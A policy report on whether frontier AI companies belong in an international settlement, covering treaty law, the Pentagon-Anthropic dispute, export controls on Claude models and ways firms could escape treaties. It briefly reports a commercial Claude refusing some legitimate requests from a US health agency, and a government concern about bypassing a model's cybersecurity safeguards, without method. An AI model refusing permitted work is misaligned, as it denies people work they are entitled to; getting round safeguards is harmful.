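# Frontier AI Companies as Parties to an International Settlement

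## The question and the legal background

Governments have begun to negotiate with one another about artificial intelligence (AI), but private companies build and run most of the advanced systems that such talks concern. Any lasting agreement between states over AI would therefore depend on firms that may have had no part in making it. People disagree about whether those firms should have a place in it.

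The talks between the United States and China in the autumn of 2026 show the difficulty on a small scale. In September, the White House announced that a joint "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, and they had already agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents.

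President Donald Trump then met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November. "We're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us," Trump told reporters afterwards. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details of their content or timing. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent described an agreement that no major military operation should start without a human involved. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gave a more general Chinese account, in which Xi called on both countries to coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how the arrangement would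 work or how anyone would monitor it.

No company is a party to any of this, though much of it concerns what companies do. Developers such as OpenAI in the United States and DeepSeek in China test their own models and choose when to release them. If a serious incident occurs in a company's data centre, the US or Chinese government can use the warning channel only after the company reports it or officials discover it themselves. The promise about military decisions is easier for the two governments to keep, since they command their own armed forces. A limit on training new models, or a division of the wealth that AI produces, would depend far more on the companies.

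### Terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. A settlement is a lasting agreement among states on power, security and resources after transformative AI. Nobody has negotiated one. The Shenzhen understanding covers only one military question and some exchange of information. A settlement might have to set rules on who may build the strongest systems and who may inspect them.

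Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek, train models at or near the limit of current capability. Private firms have dominated this work for some years. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay for the American Society of International Law, cites Stanford's AI Index, which counted dozens of significant models released in 2022, all but three of them from industry.

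A company's home state is the state whose law and police power reach its headquarters, staff and main assets. This is the United States for OpenAI and Anthropic, and China for DeepSeek. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and an American parent company, so two governments have some power over it. Trump relied on the idea of a home state when he said, after his return from Shenzhen, that he would not allow "our companies" to build data centres abroad.

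A party to an agreement is an actor that has consented to it and owes duties under it in its own name. A seat is broader and covers any formal role a company has in a settlement, from being heard to voting. A company can have a seat without being a party, just as an expert witness can address a parliament without being a member.

### Treaties and the subjects of international law

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969, in force since 1980) sets out the basic rules on treaties. Article 2 defines a treaty as "an international agreement concluded between States in written form and governed by international law". In the same article, only a state can be a "party", which is narrower than the definition given earlier in this report. Under Article 6, every state has the capacity to conclude treaties, and the Convention does not extend that capacity to anyone else.

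A company executive could still take part in the negotiations. Article 7 allows a state to appoint a representative through "full powers", a document that names the person and the acts they may perform. It does not require this person to be an official. But the executive would then speak for the state, and the signature would bind the state. If an executive signed without such authority, the signature would have no legal effect under Article 8 unless the state later confirmed it.

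Agreements that fall outside the definition can still have legal force. Article 3 provides that an agreement between states and "other subjects of international law" does not lose its legal force because the Convention does not cover it. The same is true of unwritten agreements, which would matter for Shenzhen if the two presidents reached their understanding only orally. If two states and another subject of international law all sign one agreement, the Convention still governs what the two states owe each other.

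Article 3 does not list these other subjects. The classic guidance is the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949). Several UN agents had been harmed on duty, and the General Assembly asked the Court whether the UN itself could bring an international claim against the state responsible. The UN Charter does not expressly settle this, so the judges reasoned from the organisation's work. They wrote that the subjects of a legal system are "not necessarily identical in their nature". Some may have fewer rights than others, and the kinds of subject that exist depend on the community's needs. Member states had given the UN its own organs and tasks. The judges concluded that the members must also have given it the capacity to bring claims where its work required them, because it could not have carried out those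 tasks if fifty-eight or more foreign ministries had to act together on each claim.

The International Court of Justice concluded that the UN was an international person, which could hold rights and duties and bring claims. The UN was not a state, however, and its rights depended on its purposes and functions. In its summary, the Court added that this personality was "objective", meaning it applied even to states that were not UN members.

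The opinion contains arguments both for and against treating companies as subjects of international law. The judges left the list of subjects open and tied it to the requirements of international life, which an advocate of seats for AI companies could cite. But they based the UN's legal personality on the fact that states had founded it, given it functions and made agreements with it. A frontier AI company exists under its home state's company law, and its owners decide what it is for. On the Court's reasoning, control of an important technology would probably not be enough to make the company a subject of international law. States would have to entrust it with a task at the international level and deal with it accordingly. This is an extrapolation, since the case did not involve a company.

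States later addressed the position of international organisations explicitly in a second *Vienna Convention* (1986), on treaties to which such organisations are parties. Its preamble describes them as subjects of international law distinct from states and notes that they have the capacity to conclude treaties. Governments set up these organisations, and no comparable convention covers companies.

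### How a treaty reaches a company

A treaty ordinarily reaches a company through its home state, without the company signing anything. For example, the United States and China might agree that nobody will train a model with more than a fixed amount of compute (the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models) unless inspectors have access. Both governments would sign. If the treaty required ratification, they would consent to be bound by ratifying it, under Article 14 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, and Article 18 would oblige them not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. Once the treaty was in force, Article 26 would require each state to perform it in good faith, and Article 29 would apply it to each state's entire territory, including every data centre there.

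The duty still rests on the state. To pass it on, the legislature normally enacts a statute that requires companies to report large training runs, admit inspectors and stay below the limit, and penalizes those that don't. In some countries, the courts apply certain treaty rules directly. A regulator then checks compliance, and prosecutors take offenders to court. International standards can reach companies in the same way. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) gives the example of Basel III, a set of international capital requirements for banks that national regulators enforced.

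Suppose an American company secretly trains a larger model than the treaty permits. It has broken American law, and the US government can prosecute it. Under the treaty, China has a claim against the United States for failing to keep its promise, but not against the company. The United States could not defend itself by saying that Congress had never passed the statute, or that American law gave inspectors no right of entry, because Article 27 bars a party from using its internal law to justify breaking a treaty. The one exception, in Article 46, concerns a state's own rules on who may conclude treaties.

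A company's home state can bind it by statute without its consent. Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties protects a third state from treaty obligations it has not accepted, but it does not shield a company from its home state's laws. Article 34 also limits how far this approach reaches. If a company moved its chips and staff to a country outside the treaty, that country would owe the other states nothing under it, even if the home state still claimed authority over the company abroad.

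International law therefore does not require the companies to be included, so the case for including them has to rest on practical grounds. A company's home state may be unable or unwilling to see or stop what the company does.

### Grades of seat

A seat can amount to very little or to a great deal. Five grades cover most of the range:

- Consultation: states hear the companies and then decide alone, as when AI executives joined the leaders of the G7 countries for lunch in June 2026.
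- Pledge: a company publicly promises to do something, and no court can hold it to the promise.
- Contract: a company and a state exchange promises that a court or an arbitral tribunal can enforce.
- Signature of a linked operating agreement: states conclude a treaty, and companies that they name sign a second agreement attached to it, as under the treaty on the satellite organisation Intelsat.
- Vote: a company helps to take decisions in a body that the settlement creates, and the others must count its vote.

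Consultation, pledges and contracts need no change in international law. A linked operating agreement keeps the treaty itself between states, which avoids the question of whether a company can be a party to it. Companies can vote only if the states provide for it in the treaty or in the rules of the body concerned.

A company that acts with the state's powers does not fit on this scale. Chartered companies were private trading companies to which states granted rights such as making treaties and waging war, and they dealt directly with foreign rulers. *Silicon Sovereigns* compares the power of today's technology giants to the East India Company's in the early nineteenth century, when, by the essay's figures, the company controlled half of global trade and had an army. The essay concedes that modern firms lack comparable economic and military power, though their cultural and political influence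 is arguably greater. A frontier AI company that sold its services to an army would still be a contractor. It would come closer to the chartered companies if a government let it decide, in the government's name, how to use force or what to promise another state.

### Three positions

One view is that the companies need a seat because states cannot guarantee what the companies will do. A government that promises limits on AI is making promises about systems that other people own and understand better than its officials do. *Silicon Sovereigns* gives this view some support by suggesting that the most important divide over AI may run between public and private power, rather than between East and West or North and South. It also describes government lawyers as hopelessly outgunned when they try to apply antitrust and intellectual property law to technology companies. According to Brookings, the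 executives at the G7 meeting likewise appeared as "indispensable partners" and asked governments to share some oversight with them through common standards. Those who favour a seat want the companies themselves to make promises in the settlement and to provide the information that only they hold.

Others reply that the home state can and should speak for its companies. It has the police, the courts and the power to license or forbid. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, as Global Times reported, and firms under American jurisdiction have to follow such rules whether or not they agree with them. Supporters of this view also point to accountability, since voters can remove a government but not a company's board, and a foreign state that relies on a promise wants to know which government will answer for it. Sam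 Altman, the head of OpenAI, warned the G7 leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine."

Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, argue that it is too simple to treat the state and the company as rivals, as both views can. In their cases from the United States, the European Union, China and Russia, each side can strengthen the other's power as well as erode it. This complicates the case for relying on the home state, because a government that gains power from its AI companies may be able to restrain them but have little wish to do so.

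The remaining position is that a seat would do harm even if it were useful, because it would let companies help write the rules meant to restrain them and give them a standing that states might later find hard to withdraw. *Silicon Sovereigns* says that the AI summit in Paris in February 2025 at times resembled a trade fair more than an intergovernmental meeting to rein in the private sector. It also reports a finding by the UN's AI Advisory Body that the seven members of the G7 were party to all of the prominent international AI governance initiatives it examined, while more than a hundred states were party to none. Seats for a handful of American and Chinese firms would put those firms ahead of most of the world's governments.

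Brookings shares part of this worry but draws a milder conclusion. It expects companies to prefer purely technical standards, which would offer "the appearance of accountability but without substance". It recommends keeping industry in the process, adding civil society, putting governments in charge and making the results enforceable. This objection concerns the terms on which companies take part, so it is compatible with giving them a modest role.

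A settlement could fail without the companies and also be damaged by their presence, so states might have to weigh one loss against the other. Whether a home state can speak for its companies is more a question of fact, and depends on what the companies control and what a government can make them hand over or stop.

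## What the companies control and what their home state can compel

A frontier AI company has five assets that matter to a settlement: its model weights, the compute that runs them, its research staff, its unpublished methods, and the services that governments and other customers use every day. A home state could seize some of these within hours, but others would lose much of their value if seized.

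### Model weights

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model. The developer holds the original, but others often hold copies too. US intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Since March 2025, the Pentagon has had special versions called Claude Gov, which it accesses through Anthropic's partners' platforms.

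In a lawsuit over those versions, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The company also cannot see what users type into it. The model stays as it was on delivery, and the only way to update it is to train a new one and replace the old one completely.

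A state that seized the weights would therefore have a working model on the first day, and the model would lose value only as competitors released better ones. But the seized copy would keep whatever behaviour the developer had trained into it. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the government and outside partners to fix this. A government could try to retrain a seized model itself, but it would need people who knew how to remove the refusals without making the model worse.

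### Compute

The United States had about 75 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025, and China had 15 per cent, according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations. GPU cluster performance measures how well the graphics chips that train and run AI models work together. The figures are more than a year old in a fast-growing industry, and they are broken down by country rather than by owner.

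Ownership of compute matters because many developers rent it. Anthropic and OpenAI have rented much of theirs from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whereas Google DeepMind can use its parent company's data centres. If the US government took over Anthropic, it would acquire the company's rental contracts and would also have to deal with the cloud companies. Most of them are American, which makes this easier for the United States than it would be for almost any other country.

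Compute is the asset a state can most easily shut down. A large data centre cannot be hidden or moved quickly, and it usually draws its power from a public grid. Singh and Reuel write that a government can cut off the electricity or threaten to, restrict the supply of chips, or require companies to use data centres that it runs. They cite a forecast by the International Energy Agency that data centres worldwide will need about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity by 2030, more than double the earlier level. Companies that build their own power plants would be less exposed.

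Running a seized data centre is harder than switching it off, because the government would need maintenance technicians and a supply of replacement chips. It could probably hire technicians more easily than AI researchers.

### Research staff and unpublished methods

Segal writes that the ability to build the next model lies mainly in the frontier companies, along with the best understanding of what current models can and cannot do. Some of this exists as code, training data and records of past experiments, which a state could obtain through a court order or by buying the company. Developers guard such material closely. Singh and Reuel cite GPT-4, whose size, hardware and training method OpenAI declined to disclose. Researchers also know a good deal that nobody has written down, such as which approaches failed and why. A government that obtained the files without the researchers would know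 how the company built its last model but would have to work out how to build the next one itself.

A state cannot seize a researcher's skill. American courts generally refuse to order an employee to perform a contract of personal service. A harsher government could force researchers to come to work, but its officials would struggle to tell whether they were doing their best. The Pentagon tests Claude by giving it prompts that resemble real tasks and comparing its answers with those of other models and of people. Such tests can identify a bad model, but they can't show whether a willing team would have built a better one.

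Staff can also act together. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, most of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within days. Employees sometimes support other companies too. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reproduces a brief supporting Anthropic that employees of OpenAI and Google filed in a personal capacity.

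Many researchers might stay after a takeover. Frontier research needs enormous amounts of compute, and if the state controlled most of it, those who left might have nowhere comparable to go. Governments have recruited leading scientists for secret work, most famously for the Manhattan Project, but those scientists had mostly chosen to come, in the middle of a world war. Many of today's researchers also have another country to return to. By Segal's figures, China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, while the United States attracts the most talented.

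### Running services

Most customers send requests to servers that the developer or a cloud company operates and have no copy of the model themselves, so the developer can cut them off at any time. Segal warns that technology companies could do this to weaker states in a dispute over tax or content moderation. A government that relies on such a service depends on the company and also on the company's home state, which can order the company to stop providing it.

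The home state can become dependent on the companies too. The Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the war with Iran even after it had fallen out with Anthropic. When Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, he gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out.

If a state took over a running service, the service would probably keep working for a while, as long as enough engineers stayed to repair faults and keep out intruders. Foreign customers might leave, because they would now be sending their data to another government.

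### Procurement terms: the Pentagon and Anthropic

A home state can start by using its position as a customer, which is the mildest way to influence a company because the company can refuse the terms. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic began this way, and the government then took harsher measures.

In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial terms. For example, they allowed offensive cyber operations. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and kill targets without human control. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

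That autumn, the Pentagon asked for a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. In emails to the Pentagon, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet be trusted to kill without supervision and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI would make possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

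On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate the company a "supply chain risk" and shut it out of government work, or might compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused. On 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal designation followed within days. According to Thubron's *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*, Anthropic was reportedly the first American company to receive this label, which is more commonly associated with foreign adversaries.

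The government had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. She noted that the day after Hegseth signed the designation, his under secretary, Emil Michael, was still exchanging draft contracts with Amodei and wrote that they were "very close". The government had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

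A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute on 25 September, by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block work that the department considered authorised. On this view, the company's motives did not matter, however noble. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, and ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her as writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

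The two rulings concern different statutes and different stages of a model's life. Lin addressed the government's claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model it had already delivered, while Katsas was concerned with how the company designs Claude. Since every update is a new model, the Pentagon would have to trust the developer again each time. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defended the Pentagon on similar grounds, arguing that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a crucial supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

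On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

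So far, neither side has made the other give in. The Pentagon has not obtained Claude on its own terms. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the department was not using it for "war activities", according to a transcript excerpt in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But the Pentagon had other suppliers, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that those suppliers had never raised such concerns. Anthropic kept its two restrictions and can still sell to other parts of the government. It says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business, a figure no court has confirmed. Yet its Nasdaq listing on 19 November raised $81.3 billion, the most ever raised in a stock market listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

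Procurement let the US government drop a supplier and hurt it, but not force it to change its terms. A smaller company, or one that depended on military contracts, might have agreed by the deadline. If a settlement required an American company to do something it strongly opposed, the government would need more than purchasing power to compel it.

### Licensing and export controls

The United States has no licensing law that would forbid a company to train or release a frontier model without official approval. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, if the companies agree. The director of the National Security Agency leads the process. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, reports that Trump had called off signing an earlier version in May because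 he feared it would weaken the American lead over China.

In a voluntary review, officials see only what companies are willing to show them. A compulsory licence would be stronger, since the state could hold up a release until it was satisfied. But regulators would still have to judge models that the companies understand better than they do. The government could also abuse the process. O'Brien quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who feared that the discretion given to the NSA director would let the government "weaponize" the review against companies it was fighting, such as Anthropic.

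Ten days after the executive order, the government used a compulsory power. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The directive covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department.

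The government was apparently concerned about a way to bypass the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding flaws in software. Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said that the government's letter gave no specific details, but it complied. Because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, it switched off both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, including Americans. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note for the law firm's clients, calls this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

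The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Some American organisations had already regained access to Mythos 5 under separate government approval, according to Mitchell's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* (2026). For almost three weeks, the US government decided who could use a private company's best models.

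In June, the government got Anthropic to comply within hours, though the company had defied it in February. This was partly because violating export controls can be a crime, while refusing a contract is not. The June demand also required Anthropic only to stop doing something, and officials could check by trying to use the models. In February, the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to agree to uses that the company considered dangerous, and to keep supplying new models for them.

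Export controls also have limits. They govern who gets access to a technology, so they would not normally stop a company from training a larger model at home with American staff. They can affect more people than intended, as when American customers lost service. They can also drive foreign customers away. Segal warns that if Washington oversteps or politicises its relations with AI companies, its partners may come to mistrust American technology.

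The June order matters for any settlement that promises other countries a share in the benefits of AI. If Anthropic signed a contract to provide its best models to hospitals in Kenya for twenty years, the US government could end that service in an evening, and the company would in practice have to comply. Kenya would need a promise from the US government as well as from Anthropic, and the government's promise would matter more.

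### Compulsory orders and nationalisation

Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. This 1950 law allows the president to make companies accept and prioritise orders for national defence. Lin noted that this fitted badly with Hegseth's other threat, because using the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security rather than as a danger to it. Hegseth never used the Act, so the dispute did not settle whether it could force a company to provide AI without its usual restrictions.

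How much such an order would achieve depends on what it demanded. An order to leave an existing model in place under new terms would be simple, because the Pentagon already had Claude running on its systems and Anthropic could not see or stop its use there. If the model refused certain tasks, Anthropic's engineers would have to retrain it, and some might resign first. An order to keep producing the world's best models for ten years would be nearly unenforceable. The government could punish the company for missing a delivery date, but it would struggle to prove that the company could have built a better model.

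A state could also become a part-owner. In 2025, the US government took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel, without a seat on the board. A similar stake in an AI company would give the public part of the profits, which could help fund a settlement that shared out the wealth from AI. With board seats, the government would also learn of new models earlier. But as a minority shareholder, the government could be outvoted, and it would have no more power over the staff than before.

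Full nationalisation would give the state the weights, the code, the company's contracts and the right to dismiss its managers. The president probably could not nationalise a company alone, since the Supreme Court stopped Harry Truman from seizing steel mills by executive order in 1952. The US Constitution also requires fair compensation, and Anthropic's offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion.

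The government would then have to keep paying for research. Segal puts federal spending on non-defence AI research at about $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, compared with more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024. If Washington nationalised only one company, its competitors would immediately try to hire the researchers. Nationalising all of them would prevent this but would leave the government responsible for the whole industry, with no rival firm to compare its performance against.

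Nationalisation could still help a settlement. If states agreed to stop developing more powerful models, a government that owned the companies could end the work, and it would matter much less if the staff were unhappy. Obligations that need the staff to keep working well, such as developing AI for other countries or finding out why a model behaves dangerously, would be harder to meet.

### How Beijing reaches its companies

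Segal writes that Chinese companies' interests do not always match those of the state, but that there is little doubt the Chinese Communist Party is in command. The party sets long-term strategy and steers private firms towards it, and a policy of "military-civil fusion" speeds the transfer of technologies such as AI to the armed forces. Many large firms also have party committees, and the state holds small stakes with special rights in parts of some technology groups, including ByteDance and Alibaba.

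The clearest comparison with Anthropic is Ant Group, the Chinese payments company. In October 2020, its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised China's financial regulators. Days later, the authorities halted Ant's stock market listing, which would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was due to start. Ant then restructured its business under official supervision. Anthropic also publicly quarrelled with its government, but it went to court, won one of its two cases and completed a record listing while the other case was still under way.

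A Chinese developer such as DeepSeek would struggle to refuse an explicit order from Beijing for long. It has more freedom when officials have not given an order or do not know what to ask for. Its managers could play down a problem, delay a report or understate the size of a training run. Officials everywhere depend on what engineers tell them, and a Communist Party committee made up of employees may share the company's interest in avoiding trouble. Researchers can also try to leave the country, although the state can restrict their travel.

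DeepSeek has also published the weights of its main models for anyone to download. Beijing could forbid the next release, but neither the government nor the company can recall the copies that people already have. China therefore could not keep a promise to withhold an existing open model from certain users, however firmly the Communist Party controlled DeepSeek.

For other states, the greater worry is that a Chinese company would follow Beijing's wishes too readily. If the government decided to break the settlement in secret, the company would be unlikely to object or sue. A foreign diplomat can see quite precisely from American court records what Washington failed to get from Anthropic and why. China offers no comparable record, so outsiders would have to judge Beijing's intentions mostly from what Chinese companies did.

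### The delivery test

A negotiator could test any proposed term by asking whether the state can ensure that the company meets the obligation for the required period. The answer can vary with the state, the company, the obligation and the length of the period.

Which states join an agreement matters because some companies, such as Google DeepMind, are subject to more than one. An agreement that depended on DeepMind's London researchers would need the United Kingdom as well as the United States. Most countries have no frontier company. Segal counts forty notable models from the United States in 2024, fifteen from China and three from Europe. A promise from the government of a country without a frontier company would cover the data centres and customers in its territory, but not the developers.

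How well a home state can enforce an obligation depends on what the obligation is, because states are better at stopping companies from doing things than at making them do things. The home state is well placed to enforce a limit on training compute, since data centres are visible and inspectors can compare a company's reports with its electricity use. The US government could probably also collect a share of AI profits for an international fund, because it already taxes companies, provided they kept their profits within its reach.

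The United States would find it much harder to make Anthropic or OpenAI search its own models for dangerous abilities and report the results candidly. Congress could require the reports and punish lies, but a company that didn't want bad news could assign a few junior staff to the search and truthfully report that they had found nothing. If other states needed the search done properly, they would need the company's willing cooperation, so its consent would be worth bargaining for.

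When a home state promises to control its companies, it is most likely to overstate how long that control will last. Trump repealed many of Joe Biden's rules on AI within hours of returning to office. Hegseth called his decision against Anthropic "final", but by April the White House and the company were discussing how to work together on Mythos, Anthropic's new model. A new president can revoke a predecessor's executive orders, so a foreign government would want at least an act of Congress, preferably one that the courts had already upheld. Even a law can become ineffective while it remains in force. If companies learned to train equally powerful models with a tenth of the compute, a compute limit set in 2027 would no longer restrain them, and they would know this before their governments did.

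## How a company could escape an agreement between states

A government's promise to control its AI companies holds only while the companies remain within its reach and the government still wants to control them. A company that disliked a settlement could undermine either condition, for example by moving its data centres abroad or persuading its home state to withdraw.

### A draft treaty that makes states answerable

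Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, draft the full text of a treaty against building superintelligence, which they define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants such development halted worldwide. Their draft is narrower than a settlement would be, because it restricts AI development and does not address the division of wealth and power. But it specifies governments' obligations to one another for the conduct of private developers.

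Only states could join the agreement. Each would promise not to carry out training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps used in training) and not to permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to do so. Training DeepSeek-V3, a model from late 2024, took about three times that many. For runs above 10²² operations, the government would report the company's training code and data beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run in writing.

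Each state would also have 120 days to move its AI chips into declared facilities. Groups of chips no more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would be exempt. Companies could keep ownership of the chips and use them to run existing models under monitoring.

National law would pass these duties on to companies. Scher and colleagues cite a 1998 US statute that did this for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The weak point is the word "jurisdiction", since each government is mainly responsible for what happens within its own jurisdiction.

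### Moving to a state outside the agreement

A company that wanted to keep training above the limit could try to move to a country that had not joined. It would need a government that could withstand pressure from the treaty's members, as well as electricity, chips and enough of its own researchers. Moving only its headquarters would achieve little. If OpenAI registered abroad but kept its data centres in Texas, American law would still apply to them.

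A move on this scale is hard to hide. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, according to Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s. Model weights are files, so they are much easier to move, and other governments might not notice a copy leaving.

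The draft treaty is meant to keep the chips from leaving. A state would have to give 14 days' notice of any transfer and get approval from a technical body created by the treaty, which would normally refuse sales to countries outside the agreement. The company would also struggle to buy replacements, because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips.

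If the company obtained chips anyway, Article XII would let members act against it or its host. They would normally begin with sanctions, but as a last resort they could sabotage or bomb the data centre. This is the most contestable part of the draft. A country that never joined has accepted no duty to restrict AI, so the draft justifies force against it as self-defence under the UN Charter. Many governments deny that self-defence covers a threat that has not yet materialised.

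If a frontier company moved to a country outside the agreement, member states might also gain grounds to withdraw. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state withdraw from a treaty, under narrow conditions, when circumstances have fundamentally changed. Finke thinks those conditions might be met if a non-member gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. A frontier company could give it that chance by bringing its model weights and leading staff.

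### The Metals Company and the deep seabed

A mining company has already tried to leave a treaty system in this way. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the International Seabed Authority controls mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. A private company needs a contract with the Authority and the sponsorship of a state that belongs to the Convention.

In 2011, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's Seabed Disputes Chamber gave an advisory opinion on the duties of states that sponsor seabed mining companies. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea obliges a sponsoring state to "ensure" that its company complies, which the judges read as a duty of due diligence. The state has to pass suitable laws and enforce them, and a contract with the company is not enough. If the company causes damage even though the state took all necessary and appropriate measures,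 the state is not liable. The judges also held that rich and poor sponsors generally have the same duties, since companies might otherwise seek out sponsors "of convenience" with lax rules.

The Metals Company, based in Vancouver, held exploration contracts through subsidiaries that Nauru and Tonga sponsored. It wanted to begin commercial mining, but the Authority had not agreed on rules for it, even though Nauru had triggered a two-year deadline in 2021. In March 2025, the company announced that it would seek permits from the United States instead.

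The United States has never joined the Convention. A 1980 US law lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license mining in international waters. On 24 April 2025, Trump signed an executive order to speed up these permits, and five days later the company's American subsidiary applied. Its application included seabed the company already held under its contract through Nauru.

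The Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, objected that mining outside the Authority's system would violate international law. The United States holds that deep-seabed mining is a freedom of the high seas, which countries outside the Convention keep. In July 2025, the Authority's Council asked its legal and technical experts to investigate whether contractors were breaching their obligations. In January 2026, NOAA allowed companies to apply for exploration and commercial mining together, and The Metals Company filed a combined application for a larger area of about 65,000 square kilometres. The company did not have a US permit or a commercial mine at that point.

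The company needed an American subsidiary, an old statute and a government that wanted the minerals. It did not have to move its headquarters or build a new fleet, and it openly announced the plan to investors.

Members of the Convention can still resist. Article 137 forbids them to recognise mineral rights acquired outside the system. Canada, where the company has its headquarters, and Switzerland, where its offshore partner Allseas is based, are both members and could put pressure on the companies. Other members could refuse to buy the metal. But all of these governments would have to be willing to quarrel with Washington.

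An AI company would probably find the move harder than a mining company would. A mining company can turn to the United States, but an AI settlement would almost certainly include the United States, so a developer trying to escape it would have to rely on a weaker state. AI developers also depend on a single manufacturer, TSMC, in a way that mining companies do not.

Article V of the draft AI treaty also requires each state to "ensure" that its larger chip clusters are in declared facilities. A tribunal that followed the Seabed Disputes Chamber's 2011 opinion might ask only whether the government had tried hard enough. If one hidden training run could be catastrophic, other states would want the treaty to explicitly hold a government responsible even when it has done its best.

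### American controls on data centres abroad

The United States has begun to regulate foreign data centres without a treaty. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department released a rule that extends export controls from shipping advanced chips to renting out their computing power (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The rule took effect three days later.

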